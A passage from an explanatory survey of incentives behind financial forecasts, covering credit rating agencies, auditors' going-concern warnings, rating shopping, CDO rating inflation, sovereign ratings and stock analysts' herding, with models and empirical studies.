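Suppose the contract bases interest on the lower rating, and both agencies rate the borrower in the opening example safe. If one agency switches to risky, the borrower's interest rises and its default risk goes to 30%, so the agency that switched is right and its rival is wrong. Each agency therefore has a reason to switch, and only the tough equilibrium remains. If the contract uses the higher rating, a single harsh agency doesn't change the borrower's interest or default risk and is wrong, so only the soft equilibrium remains. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts in which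 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. If interest depends on both ratings, and one tough agency is enough to bankrupt the company at once, the tough equilibrium is again the only one.

In this model, the harsh agency changes the outcome in a way that makes its rating accurate, and that accuracy wins it market share. This can happen even if the agency intends no harm. The result assumes that agencies look only at the company's present condition. Patient agencies that remember each other's past conduct could sustain a lenient arrangement even when contracts use the lower rating.

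Manso's remedy is for the borrower to pay the agency a small fee for as long as the borrower survives. When more than one rating would be accurate, the fee gives the agency a reason to choose the one that lets the borrower survive. The fee has to be small compared with the agency's concern for its reputation, so that it doesn't make an inaccurate rating worthwhile. The remedy is surprising because critics often blame the agencies' conflicts of interest on payment by borrowers.

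The next section covers whether real fees are that small, but one finding is relevant here. Herpfer and Maturana (2020), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies are slower and less likely to downgrade a company if the downgrade would raise its interest payments. A soft but accurate agency might behave this way. But the effect is stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, which suggests that for those clients the fee does more than break ties.

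### Investors who allow for the agency's motives

In Manso's model, the interest rate a borrower pays follows automatically from its rating. *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016) instead models lenders who consider why the agency chose its rating. A government needs lenders to renew their short-term loans, and it defaults if too many refuse. Each lender has some private information about the government's reserves, and so does the agency, which publishes a rating of good or bad. The agency wants only to be right, and it knows that its rating may affect whether the government defaults.

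Whether a good or a bad rating affects the outcome more depends on how much lenders need cash. When cash is scarce, a lender might renew a loan only if the chance of repayment is at least 80%. Lenders still willing to renew must already have encouraging private information, so a good rating adds little, while a bad rating contradicts that information and may stop them from renewing. A bad rating therefore has the larger effect. When cash is plentiful, even lenders with discouraging information are close to renewing, so a good rating has the larger effect.

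An agency that is unsure between two ratings will then choose the one that does more to make itself come true. In hard times it gives more bad ratings than a private observer with the same information would, and in good times more good ones. Ratings raise the risk of default when it is already high and lower it when it is already low. This resembles the pattern that Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz alleged in East Asia, but the agency's desire to be right is enough to produce it, without any bias, fee or damaged reputation.

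Lenders' scepticism limits what anyone can do about it. If a regulator ordered agencies to be generous in a crisis, lenders would discount the ratings. In the model, ratings also have no effect over a range of conditions if the agency's information is poor enough compared with the lenders'. By contrast, if a government could either survive or fail, an agency that knew its reserves exactly could decide which happened. Lenders would follow the agency's ratings wherever it drew the line between good and bad, so its forecasts would all come true. Holden and colleagues simplify how lenders combine the rating with their own information, but they expect the main result to hold without that simplification.

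### When survival is the wrong goal

Manso's case for the soft agency assumes that a company's business stays the same whatever its rating, so bankruptcy is the only loss to avoid. He acknowledges that a tough agency might be better if the owners could choose their investments. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) examines that possibility. In their model, the agency earns more from high ratings but suffers a penalty when a highly rated company fails, and an extremely large one if the company fails at once. It therefore gives the same high rating to every company except the hopeless ones.

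That rating is inflated, since some of the companies that receive it will go on to make risky investments. But investors still learn from it that the company is not about to collapse, so they charge less for financing. A company with fairly low financing costs now has more to lose from failure and may switch from a poor gamble to a safer and more valuable project. A weaker company that would otherwise have closed can afford to gamble on a project that will probably fail but might rescue it. Goldstein and Huang call this gambling for resurrection, and it wastes money that investors could have used better elsewhere.

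The total effect can be good or bad, and is more likely to be bad when the gamble has a large potential payoff. Informative ratings would always help if companies could not change their investments. Moody's acknowledges that its ratings can affect the companies it rates. Goldstein and Huang cite its description of its rating process, which includes "the effect of the rating action on the issuer".

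In *Credit Ratings and Investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023) tested a version of this model in the laboratory. They recruited 230 students in Barcelona to play investors in groups of five over fifteen rounds. In each round, every student had 100 points to keep or invest in a company run by a computer. The company started with between −400 and 200 points of its own, and each student received a rough private estimate of the amount. If the company's total funds reached 300 points, it chose a low-risk project that repaid each investor 200 points with 90% probability. If the total was between zero and 300, it chose a high-risk project that repaid with only 20% probability, and if the total was below zero, it defaulted.

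So a company with no funds of its own needed three investors. With two, the chance of repayment was 20%, and a third raised it to 90%. Half the students also saw a rating, A or B. The instructions said that A meant a 90% chance of repayment, but the rating rule also gave an A to companies that might end up with the high-risk project.

Ratings had a clear effect. Companies good enough for an A had an average of 4.3 investors when students saw the rating and 4.0 when they didn't. Companies that deserved a B had 0.4 with ratings and 0.8 without. With ratings, companies chose the low-risk project 43% of the time and the high-risk project 16% of the time, compared with 36% and 21% without ratings. Default rates did not differ significantly. The inflated ratings did more good than harm, and there was no sign of the extra risk-taking that the theory allows.

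Before each decision, the researchers asked the students to guess the company's funds and how many others would invest. The rating influenced decisions mainly through the second guess, because students who saw an A expected others to invest too, which made investing sensible. Their guesses about the company's funds and about each other did not become more accurate. This is good evidence that a published grade can coordinate people on one outcome without making them much better informed. It is weaker evidence that rating inflation is harmless, because a computer played both the company and the agency, and different payoffs could have made gambling more common.

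### Do auditors' warnings cause bankruptcies?

Researchers can look for the same effect in real companies by studying auditors' going-concern opinions. Such an opinion can lead banks to withdraw credit, and some loan contracts raise the interest rate when an auditor issues one. These opinions are also much more common before bankruptcies than at other times. That doesn't prove they cause bankruptcies, because auditors see confidential documents and talk to managers, so they may already know which companies are going to fail.

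In *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues studied 20,773 annual records of American public companies from 2000 to 2014. Auditors issued warnings in 1,535 of these records, and 282 of those (18%) were followed by a bankruptcy filing within a year, compared with 240 (1.2%) of the records without a warning. Because companies choose their own auditors, the researchers doubted that they could find a valid natural experiment. Instead, they estimated how large the effect of a warning would be under different assumptions about what auditors privately know.

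In this sensitivity analysis, the researchers first used public information, such as a company's debts, share price and credit rating, to estimate its chances of a warning and of bankruptcy. They then assumed that a hidden factor, the auditor's private information, made both events more likely or both less likely. For each of several assumed strengths of that factor, they calculated how much of the remaining connection between warnings and bankruptcies was left for the warnings themselves to explain.

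The strength of the hidden factor can be expressed as a correlation. A correlation of zero means auditors know nothing useful beyond the public data. The closer it is to one, the more the same private facts drive both the warning and the bankruptcy. The table gives the average risk of bankruptcy across all the companies, most of which never received a warning.

| Assumed correlation from private information | Risk without a warning | Risk with a warning | Effect of the warning |
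|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 10.0 points |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 6.0% | 4.1 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.7 points |

If auditors' private information is also more often bad news than good, the effect can fall to 0.3 points. Papakostas and colleagues conclude that warnings probably cause some bankruptcies, because private information would have to be extreme to explain the whole connection. But their method assumes that a warning never helps a company, when it might frighten managers into cutting costs or persuade lenders to renegotiate. Because the method excludes those cases, it cannot find that warnings are harmless on balance, so the positive sign of the estimates isn't evidence of harm. The estimates are useful for showing how quickly the effect shrinks once the analysis allows for auditors' private information.

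So it matters which row is closest to the truth. A conventional statistical model fitted to the same data gives a correlation of 0.42. The researchers treat this as roughly equivalent to the middle row, but under the conversion formula they give elsewhere in the paper, it is closer to the bottom row, where the effect is much smaller. They also distrust the conventional model because its estimate depends on convenient assumptions about the shape of the data.

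The pattern across companies is more suggestive, because it is what one would expect if warnings did their damage through loan contracts and rating downgrades. Under the assumptions of the middle row, a warning adds about 12 percentage points to the risk of companies whose debts exceed their assets by at least a tenth, and about 3 points for the others. Among the others, it adds about 6 points for companies with an S&P rating and 2.5 for those without. Even when bankruptcy follows a warning, the warning may have added little to the risk. The amusement-park company Six Flags received a warning and went bankrupt in 2009, but the same assumptions put its risk at 3.7% without the warning and 5.2% with it.

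Dutch evidence sets an upper limit on the harm from going-concern opinions. Bosman's *Accountability under pressure* identified 572 bankruptcies from 2012 to 2020 among organisations that had to have their accounts audited. It estimates that fewer than 1% of going-concern opinions were followed by bankruptcy within twelve months of the date of the accounts, and 8% within thirty-six months. Even if the opinions caused every one of those bankruptcies, they raised the companies' three-year risk by at most 8 percentage points.

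The twelve-month figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because auditors finish their work well after the date of the accounts and companies often publish late. Only 12% of the bankrupt organisations had filed audited accounts, or a valid exemption, on time in the year before they failed, and creditors cannot react to a warning they have not seen. Also, more than a third of all the warnings in the data were issued in 2020, when the pandemic made almost every company's future uncertain. Even so, a Dutch company that receives a warning usually survives, which is hard to reconcile with a strong self-fulfilling effect.

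### Clients who leave and auditors who keep quiet

Auditors have good reasons to warn regardless of the consequences. Papakostas and colleagues point out that an auditor who fails to warn before a bankruptcy may be sued, while one whose warning proves unnecessary has less to fear. Auditors also can't control what lenders do next. An auditor who considered the effect of a warning might even warn more often, because the warning would make bankruptcy more likely and so help justify the opinion. The main pressure not to warn comes from the client.

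Belgium is a good place to observe that pressure because companies there must appoint auditors for three-year terms, so a threat to leave is most credible in the third year. *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect* (2003) reports that companies were four times as likely to change auditors at the end of the term if they were warned in the final year as if they were warned in the first two. It also reports that warnings significantly raised the probability of bankruptcy, though private information is as much a problem for this estimate as for the American ones.

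Auditors appear to respond to what they stand to lose. *Auditor economic incentives and going-concern opinions* (2002) found that Belgian auditors were significantly less likely to warn clients who paid higher fees. They were also less likely to warn after losing an unusually large share of their clients in the previous year. But they didn't warn significantly less in the third year, when clients were most ready to leave, so they responded to commercial pressure without closely matching their response to the risk of losing a client. Lawsuits against auditors are rare in Belgium, so auditors there lack much of the usual reason to warn.

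From 2000, Belgium required auditors to check two fixed financial and legal criteria, which left them less room for judgement. *Rules rather than discretion in audit standards* reports that auditors then missed fewer failures, especially auditors outside the largest audit firms, but gave more false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have saved companies, since a warning that prevents a bankruptcy is usually counted as a mistaken forecast.

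Clients might leave because a warning harms them, or merely because they resent or disagree with it. *Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going-Concern Decisions* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 1997) presents a model in which clients become more willing to switch auditors as a warning's self-fulfilling effect grows stronger. *Going-concern judgments* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 2003) tested the model in a laboratory game, in which an auditor told a client what opinion to expect and the client could look for another auditor. The experiment varied whether a warning had a self-fulfilling effect. When it did, auditors warned less and clients switched more, particularly when the evidence behind the forecast was unreliable.

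The experiment is better evidence for the link than anything in the Belgian records because the researchers controlled the warning's effect directly, although players in a game risk far less than a company facing bankruptcy. The market in the experiment punished forecasters whose warnings did harm, and the forecasters learned to keep quiet. An auditor's silence may keep lenders calm long enough for a company to recover if it still can, but if the company is going to fail anyway, the silence gives its owners time to borrow and lose more money.

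## What happens to credit ratings when the rated party pays?

Under the issuer-pays model, companies and governments pay agencies to rate their bonds, and they usually want a high rating, whether or not it is accurate. Investors used to pay for ratings but now read most of them for free. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the switch to issuer-pays in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easy for subscribers to pass ratings on.

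Borrowers usually pay the rating agency a large fee when they issue a bond and a smaller one each year after that. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) reports that in January 2021 S&P charged up to 0.072% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, with a minimum of $110,000. At that rate, a $500 million bond would bring in $360,000. Manso's small fee, which the borrower pays for as long as it survives, resembles only the annual fee. The agency earns the larger fee by winning the deal, whatever happens to the borrower later.

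An issuer can put pressure on an agency only if it can manage without that agency's rating. Most American companies can't, because S&P and Moody's rate practically every taxable corporate bond sold to the American public, and if a company refuses to pay, they publish an unsolicited rating based on public information. Issuers of structured debt (debt backed by a pool of loans or other bonds) are in a much stronger position because the agencies cannot rate a pool without the issuer's data. These issuers also tend to be few and large. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an official sample of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) in which twelve arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Governments fall somewhere in between, since they can cancel a contract but the agency may go on rating them without pay.

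### The best of three honest ratings

Rating shopping means seeking several ratings and publishing only the most favourable. In 2009 the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that this practice can inflate published ratings even when every agency reports honestly.

Suppose three agencies rate the same bond. Each is equally likely to rate it one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high, so each is right on average. Their errors are independent. The issuer sees all three ratings and publishes the highest. The published rating will be too low only if all three agencies err downwards, which happens 1 time in 27. It will be too high if any agency errs upwards, which happens 19 times in 27. On average, the published rating is two-thirds of a notch too high.

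| Ratings the issuer obtains | Chance that the published rating is too high | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | none |
| 2 | 56% | 0.44 notches |
| 3 | 70% | 0.67 notches |

An investor could subtract two-thirds of a notch if they knew that the issuer had sought three ratings, but investors seldom see the ratings that an issuer rejects. Rules that let pension funds buy only investment-grade bonds are also applied to the published rating, without any deduction. The overstatement grows with the agencies' disagreement. If their errors were two notches instead of one, the published rating would be 1.33 notches too high. Issuers therefore gain most from shopping for ratings of complex securities, which agencies find hard to judge, though they would gain nothing if the agencies all made the same error. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's rating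 business, as acknowledging in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

Ratings shopping also affects which agencies prosper. If an agency's method produces ratings that are too high, issuers will choose its ratings more often and it will earn more fees, even if nobody there intended to be generous. Stricter agencies lose business and may begin to doubt their own methods.

### When the agency inflates the rating itself

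Bolton and colleagues worked out when an agency would knowingly inflate a rating. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency receives an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. A false good rating earns the agency a fee, but if the investment then defaults, the agency's reputation suffers and it loses future business.

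The agency inflates the rating if the fee is larger than the reputational loss it expects. Suppose its signal is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time. After a bad signal, the chance of default is 18%. If a default would cost the agency $2 million in future business, the expected loss is $360,000, and any larger fee makes inflating the rating profitable. In a boom, bad investments might default only 10% of the time, and any fee above $180,000 would be enough.

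Booms also bring in more investors who take ratings at face value. This makes a good rating worth more to issuers, so they will pay more for one. Agencies are especially tempted to inflate ratings for large and frequent issuers, because they stand to lose more if those issuers leave. Better rating methods could strengthen or weaken the temptation, since they make a good rating more valuable but also make a false one more likely to end in an embarrassing default.

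In this model, two agencies often serve the market worse than one because a second opinion, though it adds information, also lets the issuer shop for the higher rating. Vu and colleagues report an experiment by Rabanal and Rud that did not support this. Competition reduced the average fee and left fewer naive buyers, and both changes weakened the incentive to inflate ratings. The condition for inflation is plausible, but whether competition makes it easier to meet depends on how far fees fall and how much reputation is still worth to each agency.

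### The years when only Moody's charged issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P went on charging investors until 1974. For those four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

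A general improvement in credit quality can't easily explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings too. The increase also occurred only on bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

But higher ratings could also be more accurate. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies take a company's confidential information into account only if the company pays. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies adopted issuer-pays, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. It interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign that ratings became more informative.

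The two findings are compatible. Confidential information probably matters most for weak companies, whose prospects are hardest to judge from outside, so it could explain the rise in ratings on bonds of low credit quality. It explains the rise on bonds with high fees less convincingly. The 1974 switch is good evidence that S&P's ratings changed when its paying customers changed, but weaker evidence that the ratings became less accurate.

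### What happened as Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn studied a different kind of commercial pressure, the growth of Fitch into a third large rating agency. Fitch had been a minor competitor until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with another agency in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. In the median American industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, which allowed Becker and Milbourn to compare them. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in one branch of transport.

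The researchers used Fitch's share of bond ratings in each industry and year from 1995 to 2006 to measure the competition that S&P and Moody's faced. They asked whether the two older agencies' ratings had changed in level, in how closely they were related to bond yields, and in how well they predicted default.

Ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A difference of one standard deviation in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) was associated with an average increase of 0.19 notches in company ratings, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch. With controls for each company's fixed characteristics and its accounts, the increase was closer to one company in nine, and the evidence for it was weaker. For individual bonds, it was about one bond in seventeen. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more reason to care about their ratings.

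Ratings were also less closely related to yields where competition was stronger. Becker and Milbourn compared industries and years at the 25th percentile of Fitch's share (13%) with those at the 75th (31%). At the higher share, the same difference in rating corresponded to a difference in yield only two-thirds as large. Investors, who were risking their own money, evidently found the ratings less informative or disagreed with them more often.

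The default results look the most dramatic. At the lower level of competition, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment-grade. At the higher level, they were only 2.2 times as likely. But this comparison does not control for the year, and Fitch's share was higher in later years. The estimates imply that most of the change came from speculative companies, whose default rate fell from about 2.4% to about 1%, while the investment-grade rate rose only from about 0.3% to 0.5%. A calmer economy could explain much of this change. A comparison that controlled for year, industry and company accounts still found that the ratings lost almost two-thirds of their predictive power as competition increased, though it depends on fewer than 200 defaults.

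Several other explanations could fit the overall pattern:

- *Fitch may have grown fastest in booming industries.* Its share was unrelated to almost every measure of industry debt, profitability and demand for ratings that the researchers tried.
- *Fitch may have picked bonds with high ratings.* The bonds it rated actually tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, perhaps because disappointed companies wanted another opinion.
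- *Fitch may have done best where default was hard to predict.* Accounting data predicted default about equally well whether Fitch's share was high or low.
- *Companies may have been shopping.* They could add a rating from Fitch, but they could not suppress the ones from S&P and Moody's, and the study measured only those two.

As a further check, Becker and Milbourn predicted each industry's level of competition from Fitch's market share in 1995, assuming that Fitch's share would grow fastest where it had started smallest. The estimated rise in ratings was larger, about half a notch, but they caution against relying on the size of this estimate.

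Their preferred explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for many years has a lot to lose from an inaccurate rating today, and a new rival reduces those expected profits. This is plausible, but other researchers dispute the finding. According to Vu and colleagues, Bae and co-authors, using similar data, found that the effect disappeared once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries and left out regulated companies. A later study by Bae and co-authors found a similar pattern in Canada, where the smaller agency DBRS gave more favourable and less informative ratings as S&P's market share grew. The American result is best treated as suggestive, especially the rise in rating levels, which was modest.

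### Structured debt before 2008

Rating inflation was easier to see in collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. To create one, a bank pools loans or bonds and divides the right to their payments into slices called tranches. Losses reach the lowest tranche first and the top tranche last, so an agency may rate the top tranche AAA even if nothing in the pool would earn that rating on its own. The agency's most important decision is how large the AAA tranche can be. If its model limits that tranche to 65% of a $500 million pool but the agency allows 75%, the bank can sell another $50 million of AAA debt.

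Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often adjusted its model's results upward, adding more and more to AAA tranches over time. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, and the usual reasons for departing from a model explained little of this pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, so the model seems to have been more accurate than the adjusted ratings in these cases, although analysts can have good grounds for overruling a model.

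A second study, Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), compared the assumptions of two departments within one agency, the division that rated new CDOs and the surveillance department that monitored them afterwards. The two departments had different financial incentives, and the ratings division made the more favourable assumptions. Neither changes in the pools, long delays between the two reports, nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the gap. Because both departments belonged to the same company, differences in corporate culture or expertise between agencies can't explain it either. The CDOs that received the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later.

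Competition seems to have contributed. Vu and colleagues report that Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that both Moody's and S&P deliberately adjusted their CDO ratings when they faced competition. This goes beyond shopping, in which the agencies only give their honest opinions.

These ratings affected outcomes by influencing which debt was issued. Pension funds, banks and insurers that could not have bought the lower-rated securities in a pool could buy AAA tranches made from them. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) describes CDOs as key to the growth of asset-backed securities between 2004 and 2007, because they turned lower-rated securities into collateral for AAA ones. A bank that could sell its weaker securities to a CDO had less reason to stop making them. When the loans went bad, banks, insurers and asset managers wrote down about $520 billion, according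 to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009).

Nobody knows exactly how much of this debt would have gone unsold under stricter ratings, and rising house prices and cheap credit would have encouraged risky lending anyway. But the AAA grade made much of it saleable to investors whose rules required high ratings, so the effect of lenient ratings is unlikely to have been small.

The generous ratings forecast safety but helped finance debt that failed, so they were not self-fulfilling, at least not for long. They did encourage more issuance, and the agencies were paid to rate each additional deal. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. The agencies' influence on the outcome was therefore more closely tied to their revenue in this market than in corporate or sovereign ratings.

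### Governments that drop their agency

Most governments pay for their ratings, and some have dropped an agency after a downgrade. Turkey ended its contract with S&P in January 2013 after several downgrades. *First-mover disadvantage* (Klusak, Kraemer and Vu, 2021) tested whether agencies generally risk losing a government's business when they downgrade it, using ratings of 102 countries by S&P, Moody's and Fitch between 2000 and early 2019. Kraemer had previously run sovereign ratings at S&P.

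One study found 55 episodes in which S&P, Moody's and Fitch all downgraded a government within five years, after a period of stable or rising ratings. S&P moved first in 62% of them, Moody's in 24% and Fitch in 15%. When a government fell from investment grade to speculative grade, S&P moved first in eight cases out of ten.

Klusak and colleagues then searched S&P's press releases for governments that had stopped paying it for ratings. They estimate that a one-notch downgrade by S&P raised the probability of a lost contract three years later by 2.4 percentage points. The effect was 3.3 points for governments with less than $100 billion of debt outstanding and close to zero for larger borrowers.

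Their estimates don't support their image of a mousetrap, in which the first mouse is crushed and the next two share the cheese. The 2.4 points apply to any downgrade by S&P, and the extra effect of moving first was slightly negative and not statistically significant. They also lacked comparable records of cancelled contracts at Moody's and Fitch, so the agencies that downgraded later may have lost clients just as often.

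The list of lost contracts raises another doubt. It contains 22 governments, and S&P announced the changes for 14 of them on a single day, 24 February 2011. The 14 included Germany, Switzerland and the United States, which S&P did not downgrade until that August. Fourteen governments are unlikely to have taken offence at once, so an administrative change at S&P seems a more natural explanation. This problem affects the estimate for small borrowers less, because most of the 14 were large, but that estimate depends on a handful of cases, including Gabon, Tunisia, Guernsey and the Isle of Man.

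Even if the estimate is right, the effect is small. S&P made about 310 sovereign downgrades in the 17 years for which the study gives monthly figures. If each one raised the chance of losing a contract by 2.4 percentage points, S&P would have lost seven or eight contracts as a result. S&P's share of the sovereign ratings in a region also fell by about 0.2 percentage points after a downgrade, equivalent to about a tenth of one country in a region with 48.

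An agency can lose more than the government's own fee when a government ends its contract, because it usually rates a country's companies only after it has rated the government. Vu and colleagues found that S&P's first ratings of 24 governments between 2000 and 2018 led to first ratings for 141 banks and companies, about six per government. But S&P often keeps its rating of a government that stops paying for it, as it did with Turkey, and can then keep rating companies there. A 2.4% chance of losing a client would hardly persuade an agency to falsify a rating, but it might make a sales manager nervous, and the analysts could notice.

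As with auditors' clients, it is unclear whether governments leave because of the harm or out of resentment. Cancelling the contract does not remove an unsolicited rating, so anger explains their leaving at least as well as self-protection does.

If governments did punish whichever agency downgraded them first, agencies would have a reason to wait for one another. This would be a form of herding, which means moving a forecast closer to other people's forecasts than one's own information justifies. The agencies' downgrades do cluster. Klusak and colleagues estimate that after S&P downgraded a government, Moody's was 3.2 times as likely to downgrade it at any given moment as it would otherwise have been, and Fitch 3.9 times as likely. S&P was 3.4 times as likely to downgrade after Moody's had, so it looks less independent than its record of moving first suggests.

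These figures overstate herding, perhaps greatly. The researchers counted a downgrade only if it belonged to an episode in which all three agencies eventually downgraded, so the other two were bound to follow within five years. All three also read the same budget figures and watch the same elections. Across all episodes, including upgrades, Fitch typically took 210 days to follow the first agency and Moody's took 364, which suggests that neither was simply copying. Good evidence of herding would require a natural experiment, such as a change in one agency's formula.

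Competition may have affected sovereign ratings as well. Vu and colleagues found that when Fitch's share of a region's sovereign ratings was one standard deviation higher, Moody's ratings there were on average 1.6 notches higher and S&P's were 1 notch higher. The pattern was stronger where the government paid for its rating. These effects are several times larger than those Becker and Milbourn found for companies, so other changes in the same regions probably account for part of them.

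A single lenient rating can matter a great deal to a government. DBRS was once the only one of the four agencies still rating Portugal investment grade. Its rating allowed banks to use Portuguese bonds as collateral at the European Central Bank and kept the bonds eligible for the central bank's purchases. If DBRS had agreed with its larger rivals, Portugal's banks could have been in serious trouble. DBRS's ratings were on average 0.3 notches higher than its competitors', so Vu and colleagues suspect it was lenient to win business, but Portugal's recovery suggests the rating was not reckless.

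### The case that reputation keeps agencies honest

The agencies argue that selling favourable ratings would soon lose them customers, because borrowers pay for a rating only if investors trust it enough to lend to them more cheaply. S&P and Moody's have both said publicly that reputation matters more to them than revenue.

There is some evidence that concern for reputation restrains rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison of ratings by Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which concluded that this concern outweighed the conflict of interest. Consistent with this, S&P kept downgrading governments before its rivals did for most of two decades, even if doing so lost it clients. When DBRS expanded, the three larger agencies became stricter, which Vu and colleagues interpret as an effort to protect their reputations and make DBRS look less credible.

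Good borrowers can also put pressure on a rating agency to be accurate. Ahmed (2014), in *Competition in lending and credit ratings*, presents a model in which companies can borrow from bond investors, who know only the rating, or from banks, which can find out how sound a company is but charge more. If ratings do not distinguish strong companies from weak ones, the strong ones pay too much in the bond market. They have to accept this while bank loans are expensive, but once bank loans become cheaper they can switch to banks, and the agency has to make its ratings informative to keep them.

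Ahmed tested this with two events that made bank loans more available relative to bonds for some companies. In 1989 the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert temporarily shut the market for speculative bonds. In 1994 a law made it easier for American banks to open branches in other states, which mainly helped younger companies. After each event, ratings influenced the affected companies' bond yields more than before, relative to other companies. This shows that investors gave the ratings more weight, but it is less direct evidence that the ratings predicted default better.

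Concern for its reputation restrains an agency only if investors can find out that its ratings were wrong while the agency still cares. Finding out is slow even for corporate bonds, which an agency may first rate ten or twenty years before they fall due. It was harder still for CDOs in 2005, when the products were new, defaults were rare and fees were growing every year. According to Vu and colleagues, Cornaggia and co-authors found that Moody's ratings were most inflated for structured debt, where its revenue was also increasingly concentrated. An agency can apparently be careful with one kind of customer and careless with another, so a good record in corporate bonds is only limited evidence that its other ratings are sound.

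### Private ratings for insurers

Concern for reputation restrains agencies even less when the public never sees the rating. American insurers must hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. They own a growing amount of debt with private ratings, which the agency shows only to the borrower, its lenders and their regulators. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, warned that insurers were shopping for such ratings among small agencies, and compared the practice with the subprime boom. Marc Rowan, the head of the investment firm Apollo, which owns a large life insurer, rejected the warning. Since January 2026 the association of American state insurance regulators has been able to challenge a rating that its own analysts consider at least three notches too high.

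Insurers' holdings suggest that conflicts of interest would remain even if investors paid for ratings. The borrower wants a high rating because it makes the loan cheaper, and the insurer may want one too because it reduces the capital the insurer has to hold. Policyholders have the clearest interest in accuracy, but they neither choose the agency nor see the rating. Critics and defenders could settle much of the argument by comparing later losses on private and public debt with the same grade, but that requires a common set of records and enough time for any losses to appear.

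## Are analysts rewarded for accuracy or for agreeing with others?

Stock analysts find out whether they were right much sooner than rating agencies do. They forecast a company's earnings per share, and the company publishes the actual figure within months. Databases keep each forecast under the analyst's name, so employers can see how accurate an analyst has been and how far the analyst strays from the consensus forecast, which is the average or median of analysts' current forecasts for a company. Brokerages reward accuracy, but they seem to reward optimism at least as much. They punish disagreement with the consensus mainly in beginners. Most of the evidence suggests that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus rather than stay close to it.

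### Safety in agreement

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein built a formal model of this idea in 1990, and Brett Trueman applied similar reasoning to stock analysts in 1994. Clients in these models cannot observe a forecaster's skill, so they judge it partly by comparing forecasters with one another.

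Suppose half of all analysts are skilled. Skilled analysts who study the same company reach the same view of whether it will have a good year, while unskilled ones might as well toss a coin. If a second analyst agrees with the first, the chance that the second is skilled rises from 50% to 60%. If the second disagrees, it falls to 33%. Clients can make this judgment before the company reports its results. An analyst who speaks second and doubts their own ability therefore has a reason to repeat what the first one said. Clients who suspect copying will give less credit for agreement, but they will still think less of an analyst who disagrees.

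Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues explain in *Do German security analysts herd?* (2008) that in Trueman's model, less able analysts are more likely to herd in this way. But they also describe a model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which newcomers exaggerate their own information to look talented and become cautious only once they have a reputation to protect. So concern for reputation can lead forecasters either to follow others or to exaggerate their own information.

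### A prize for the best forecast

Contests encourage forecasters to make different predictions. For example, eight economists might compete to forecast next year's growth, with those who are right sharing a prize. Growth has a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance each of being 1% or 3%. If all eight say 2%, each can expect a sixteenth of the prize on average. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth four times as much. Once four economists say 2%, two say 1% and two say 3%, no one gains by switching.

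Laster, Bennett and Geoum described this kind of competition in 1999, and Ottaviani and Sørensen later developed related models. All eight economists have the same information, yet their forecasts differ, though the average is still 2%. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, note that such contests spread forecasts out without necessarily biasing their average.

A contest can also fail to identify the best forecaster. Suppose that five companies are each equally likely to report higher or lower profits, independently. The best forecaster knows this and gives each company a 50% chance of higher profits. Twenty rivals know nothing and guess, saying either 0% or 100% for each company. Under the squared-error score, where lower is better, the best forecaster always scores 0.25 per company, or 1.25 in total. A guesser scores 1 for each mistake and averages 2.5 in total, but has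 a 19% chance of making at most one mistake and beating the best forecaster. With twenty guessers, the best forecaster wins only 1.6% of the time.

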